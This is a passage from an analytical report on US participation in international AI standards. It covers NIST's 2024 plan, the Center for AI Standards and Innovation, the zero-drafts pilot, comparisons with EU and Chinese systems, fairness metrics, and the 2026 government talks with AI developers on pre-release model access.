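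That purpose is hard to reconcile with the neutrality NIST had called for a year earlier. Other countries may hesitate to adopt a standard if its sponsors present it as an expression of American values. The conflict is only partial, since the passage concerns approaches to governance in general, and a sound test method can win support whatever its sponsors' motives. Competition was not new either, as the 2023 strategy had already accused China of using standards bodies for its own ends. The 2024 plan's emphasis on other countries' needs has mostly disappeared from the official language. In 2026, Schlenoff listed the plan among NIST's current initiatives under the heading "Positioning the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena".

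Some of the organizations that were to carry out the plan have also changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST had hoped to build standards discussions into the institute's international partnerships. It now describes CAISI's work mainly as security research and the evaluation of American and "adversary" AI systems, with voluntary agreements that let the center test leading developers' models before release. But CAISI also has a part in the new initiative on agents.

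USAID's closure probably did more damage to the plan. In 2025 the administration shut the agency down and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. NIST had named USAID as a lead agency for three federal steps, including training for participants from partner countries. Each step had at least one other lead agency, but the training was to draw on foreign aid, and USAID had the most experience of any federal agency in delivering it in poorer countries.

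### American engagement in 2026

NIST was still using the plan's three priority tiers in its March 2026 slides, which still list conformity assessment as needing more mature standards first and interpretability as needing foundational research first. To take part in a project, NIST collects views from outside, forms a position and presents it in the committees.

The slides list contributions to 15 standards projects or series, nearly all in SC 42, the main ISO and IEC committee on AI. Several match the topics NIST had called urgent in 2024. A NIST expert edits the standard on data for reporting AI incidents, and others work on the vocabulary for generative AI and on the security of AI systems. NIST was also contributing to two documents on red-teaming and one on conformity assessment schemes, so committees had started on subjects that NIST had marked as immature. This suggests that the tiers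 have limited influence over what committees take up, though starting early is not necessarily a mistake, since a draft can take years and the science may mature in that time.

Work on watermarking had moved more slowly. In 2026, two years after the plan had called for accelerated study, Schlenoff still listed a NIST challenge on watermarks in AI-generated images among "upcoming deliverables". Meanwhile, NIST had begun writing early drafts for standards committees to develop, and still coordinated agencies through the federal working group on AI standards. Newer NIST pages use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", following the executive order of September 2026, although Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for now.

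The plan also called for research into whether standards work. Evidence was thin in 2024, and the figure NIST offered came from another field. One of its studies had estimated the economic impact of its encryption standard at $250 billion over 20 years. Before the plan came out, a NIST advisory committee had recommended a project on measuring the value of standards. Lane's January 2026 report proposes that evaluators compare what happened after a standard appeared with what would have happened without it.

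Nobody can observe the second case. Companies that adopt a voluntary standard may already be more careful or better funded than those that don't, so their better results might have nothing to do with the standard. Lane suggests comparing how much each group's results change over time. Suppose errors fall by ten percentage points among companies that adopt a standard and by seven among similar companies that do not. The standard could account for about three points of the drop, provided the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Economists have used this method for years to study public programs, but according to Lane, no one had yet applied the proposed approach to standards.

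## The case for industry-led standards and the objections to it

The case for letting industry lead rests on reasoning and on the record of other technologies, because nobody has yet measured how well AI standards work. NIST and the White House both make this case in passages scattered across the three documents.

### The argument

Companies have most of the relevant knowledge. The White House gives the example of mobile phones, where a Qualcomm proposal from the 1990s became the basis for all 3G standards and a proposal from the Japanese operator NTT Docomo became LTE. TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives, applied the same reasoning to AI in its comment on the draft of the 2024 plan. It wrote that the most advanced models cost so much to develop that private companies now have many of the key people and computers.

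NIST also expects organizations to adopt a voluntary standard only if they find it useful and practical. On this view, the people who will apply a standard are well placed to write it. NIST adds that voluntary standards are easier to revise as technology changes and let adopters account for their own circumstances.

The other two premises are about how standards are made. In "well-functioning" standards bodies, according to the White House, experts choose ideas for their technical merit, regardless of the proposer's nationality or employer. Other countries should also find a standard easier to accept if no government has dictated it. The government should therefore act as one participant among many.

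The claim about expertise is hard to dispute. The claim about adoption has a gap, because the organization that chooses a standard is often not the one that needs protection. A bank chooses the standard for its lending model, and the applicants whom the model rejects have no say. Wide adoption would show that the standard suits banks, but not that it protects applicants. This matters less in telecommunications, where phones fail to connect if an interface standard is bad. A weak standard for managing risk may be very convenient to use and cause no failure that its users would notice.

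The claim about merit depends on the qualifier "well-functioning". The White House itself notes that companies propose their proprietary technologies and collect license fees when a standard includes their patents, so they have reasons to promote a design regardless of its merit.

The government has also played a larger role in this history than the argument implies. The White House credits federal research with helping to produce Wi-Fi, the C programming language and cellular communications. It also acknowledges that some standards, such as those for traffic signals, bring large public benefits but offer companies too little profit to sustain the work without public help. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Comment on NIST Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards Development* endorsed the 2019 draft's view that American leadership in AI requires active federal engagement.

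### The European and Chinese systems

In the European Union, experts still write the standards, but the European Commission decides which ones are needed. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee of the two bodies, founded in 2020, writes the text. The law presumes that companies following the standards comply with it.

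The European standards are late. The Commission asked for standards on all ten subjects by April 2025. By June 2024 the joint committee had adopted some ISO and IEC texts but had published no standards of its own. The work was apparently still under way in late November 2026, 19 months after the deadline, when Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission about the bodies developing the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

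The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and changed its timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU had only given itself more time. Her main complaint is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding.

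The Commission has also proposed changes to standard-setting in every field. It wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four and set clearer deadlines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready. US law also lets agencies write their own standards where voluntary ones are impractical, but NIST says the government usually works with the private sector to fill gaps.

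NIST contrasts the American system with those of the EU and China, which it says rely less on industry and other interested parties to settle technical content. It says governments with a larger role have more leverage to use standards for competition and geopolitical influence. NIST is describing its own country's competitors here, and it cites no Chinese AI standard in the comparison. It also offers no evidence that standards requested or directed by governments spread less widely. Europe may be a counterexample, since companies worldwide that want to sell there have a reason to follow standards that help them meet European law.

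### Who can afford to take part

Standards work takes years of expert time, which large companies can pay for more easily than charities or universities. On NIST's list of commenters on the draft 2024 plan, companies and their associations far outnumber public-interest groups such as the World Privacy Forum. The list includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Lockheed Martin, as well as trade associations and the Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives. The imbalance is probably worse on standards committees, since a comment takes only days to write.

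The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged NIST to involve civil society, academics and affected communities throughout its work on global standards. It cited the work of groups abroad, such as Data Privacy Brazil, to show why this mattered.

In response, NIST's 2024 plan proposes training and outreach, including handbooks, tutorials before meetings, workshops with the Small Business Administration, and paid training for newcomers from civil society and poorer countries. These would help people who do not know how a committee works, but would not pay anyone's salary through three years of drafting. USAID, one of the agencies that was to support participants from abroad, has since closed.

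Critics do participate when it takes few resources. In March 2026, 18 civil society groups commented jointly on NIST's draft guidance for automated benchmark tests of language models, according to EPIC (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance led the comment, which asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending. The same month, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure AI agents, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026). This participation is a reason to let a public agency do more of the early drafting. But the agency can ignore comments, whereas a committee member's objection may hold up a text.

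### When companies stay away

If companies have the expertise, standards committees need them to take part. The White House gave several reasons why American companies may not. The technology may still be developing, which makes a standard premature. A company may worry about its intellectual property, and the White House said concerns about proprietary information were particularly strong in critical and emerging technologies. A company may also prefer to spend its money on shorter-term goals, and new companies may not know the committees exist.

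Those conditions fit the leading AI developers well. Their models change within months, and they guard their training methods closely. A committee without their engineers has to rely on published research, which may omit what matters most about the newest systems.

The White House proposed better export rules and shorter visa waits, which help companies that want to attend standards meetings but do little to persuade those that would rather not. It also hoped to draw in more academics, who offer "non-vendor perspectives" but may not have access to the newest models.

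Defenders of industry-led standards can reply that companies are sometimes right not to take part. NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science may be unhelpful or "even technically incoherent", and a company does no harm by declining to help write one. That reply is fair for immature technology, but it is much weaker when a company stays away to protect a commercial secret, because the public may need the standard anyway.

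### Slow consensus and the zero drafts

Consensus takes time, and so far it has produced much more guidance on running an organization than methods for testing a system. By NIST's count in June 2024, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of its 33 in progress focused on measurement. Their subjects included classification performance, the robustness of neural networks and data quality. None of the projects covered how to measure an AI system's effects on people or society once it is in use.

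The balance had not obviously improved by June 2026. The standards on impact assessment and certifying bodies had been published, but the one for evaluating language-processing systems was still a committee draft. The two published standards were already further along in June 2024, when they were near-complete drafts and the language standard was only an approved project. Still, companies could have their AI management certified before there was an agreed international method for evaluating the language systems they sold.

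The EU's AI standards are late even though a government requested them and set a deadline, and the measurement science is immature everywhere, so industry leadership is probably not the main cause of delay. A more plausible criticism is that nobody in the American system is responsible for getting an urgent standard finished.

NIST launched its "zero drafts" pilot in March 2025 to try to remedy this. Dunietz describes the pilot in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as research and drafting meant to feed directly into formal standards work. NIST chooses a topic after asking for views, publishes an outline, and collects comments. It then writes a full draft, revises it after more comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The committee starts with a developed text, and people who would never join a committee have already had a chance to influence it.

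The pilot covers two of the four topics NIST first offered. One draft gives templates for the information developers publish about their models and data sets. The other is planned as a general framework for testing and evaluation. NIST set aside the other two topics, a map of terms for the parts of an AI system and a draft on reducing the risks of synthetic content, but may return to them if it extends the project.

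Progress has been modest. NIST released the documentation draft in July 2026, 16 months after the launch, and took comments until 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that NIST must still submit the text to a standards body before the formal process begins. For the testing framework, NIST (2025) published an outline and invited comments by 12 September 2025. As of 30 July 2026, it had still published only the outline.

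The testing draft will also leave out specific test methods. It will help an organization decide what to test and why, but it will not supply the measurements SC 42 lacks. The pilot is more likely to widen participation than to produce those measurements.

It also fits poorly with the idea of government as one participant among many, because NIST chooses the subject, sets the scope and writes the first text, and later participants have to argue against that text. NIST stresses that its drafts are only proposals, which committees will probably change. Business does not seem to object. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supports industry-led standards and calls NIST's role in bringing government and companies together on the drafts essential to American leadership.

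### Technical standards and questions of value

Some AI standards require choices that engineering cannot settle. Suppose a bank tests a lending model on two groups of 100 applicants. In one group 80 people would repay a loan, and in the other 40 would. A perfect model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors, so it passes a test that compares error rates, but it fails one that compares approval rates. To equalize approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. A committee that picks one of these tests as its measure of fairness is deciding how the bank should treat its applicants.

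In 2019 NIST tried to separate ethical and policy decisions from engineering. It put metrics, safety and trustworthiness in a table of AI standards, and listed societal and ethical considerations, governance and privacy separately as "non-technical standards to inform policy decisions". It said that specialists in law and ethics should consider the legal, societal and ethical questions, and that system owners and users would ultimately decide which risks to accept, within existing regulations and policies.

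The division between technical and non-technical standards is weak. The choice of a fairness test is ethical, though it belongs in the technical table under metrics. SC 42, a committee set up to write technical standards, has produced many documents on governance, which belongs in the non-technical table. NIST's own list of desirable features for AI standards includes sensitivity to ethics and to "the broader community's notions of acceptability". The rejected loan applicant is neither the owner nor the user of the system, so the applicant has no say if only those two decide what risk is acceptable.

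TechNet wants to keep social questions out of AI standards. It told NIST that standards should rest on scientific evidence and not "policy preferences", and that social considerations could distract from consistent, unbiased evaluation. It would leave specific cultural risks to individual countries. The civil rights groups that commented in 2026, by contrast, wanted their principles written into the evaluation guidance. TechNet's position works for some subjects, such as how to record a test result, but not for fairness, where omitting the social question usually means that someone has answered it implicitly.

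The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed a better division of labor. Its *Comments to NIST on Developing AI Standards and International Engagement* (Omaar, Prabhakar and Cory, 2024) asked NIST to work with other agencies on clear policy objectives for safety and trust in their fields, which would guide the technical standards. For example, a financial regulator could decide which disparities in lending matter, and a standards committee could work out how to measure them. Until the regulator decides, a standard can require banks to report both error rates and approval rates. This arrangement keeps the committees' expertise and leaves the choice of values to people with a public mandate, but it depends on agencies being willing to decide.

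### Developers who can decline

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard, and those most willing to take risks have the least reason to adopt a demanding one. Some critics think the risks of AI are too serious to leave to voluntary standards. The campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture both commented on the 2024 draft. In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), ControlAI argued that superintelligent AI is "too dangerous to its own country to be developed", whoever builds it. The group expects no company or country to stay in control once AI systems automate AI research. If it is right, improving the procedures of standards committees would not address the danger.

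The usual reply is that a regulation or contract can make a voluntary standard mandatory. TechNet accepts some link to regulation, and wants international AI standards to serve as "guideposts" for flexible rules that do not lock in particular methods. So the objection is mainly to the absence of binding law, and less to who writes the standards. Congress could, for example, require the leading developers to meet a safety standard written by industry experts.

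Such a law would worsen the participation problem, because a developer's own staff could help write the rule that binds the developer. It would also need tests that committees have not yet agreed on. Neither difficulty is a good reason to leave the riskiest systems to voluntary rules, since a law can require outside inspection or early access to a model before anyone has standardized a test.

### The 2026 talks on release standards

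In 2026 the government sought early access to AI models without going through the standards bodies. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government see their most advanced models before a wider release. By early July officials were negotiating voluntary standards for new models with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on *Financial Times* reporting. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines, and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad.

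These terms do not meet NIST's definition of a standard, which requires consensus and approval by a recognized body. The government was negotiating them with the companies whose products they would cover. The talks also did not meet the principles of openness and transparency that the United States defends in international standards work. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore had no official text to comment on, whereas a zero draft would have given them one.

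One reason to bypass the committees is that developers release new models every few months, while SC 42 took nearly four years to produce the basic AI vocabulary. Another is that decisions about who may use a powerful model, and when, are matters of national policy that a private standards body has no mandate to settle. The benchmarks, by contrast, raise measurement problems that NIST has spent years asking outside experts to help solve, and the government could publish the benchmarks for comment even if it kept the negotiations over access private.
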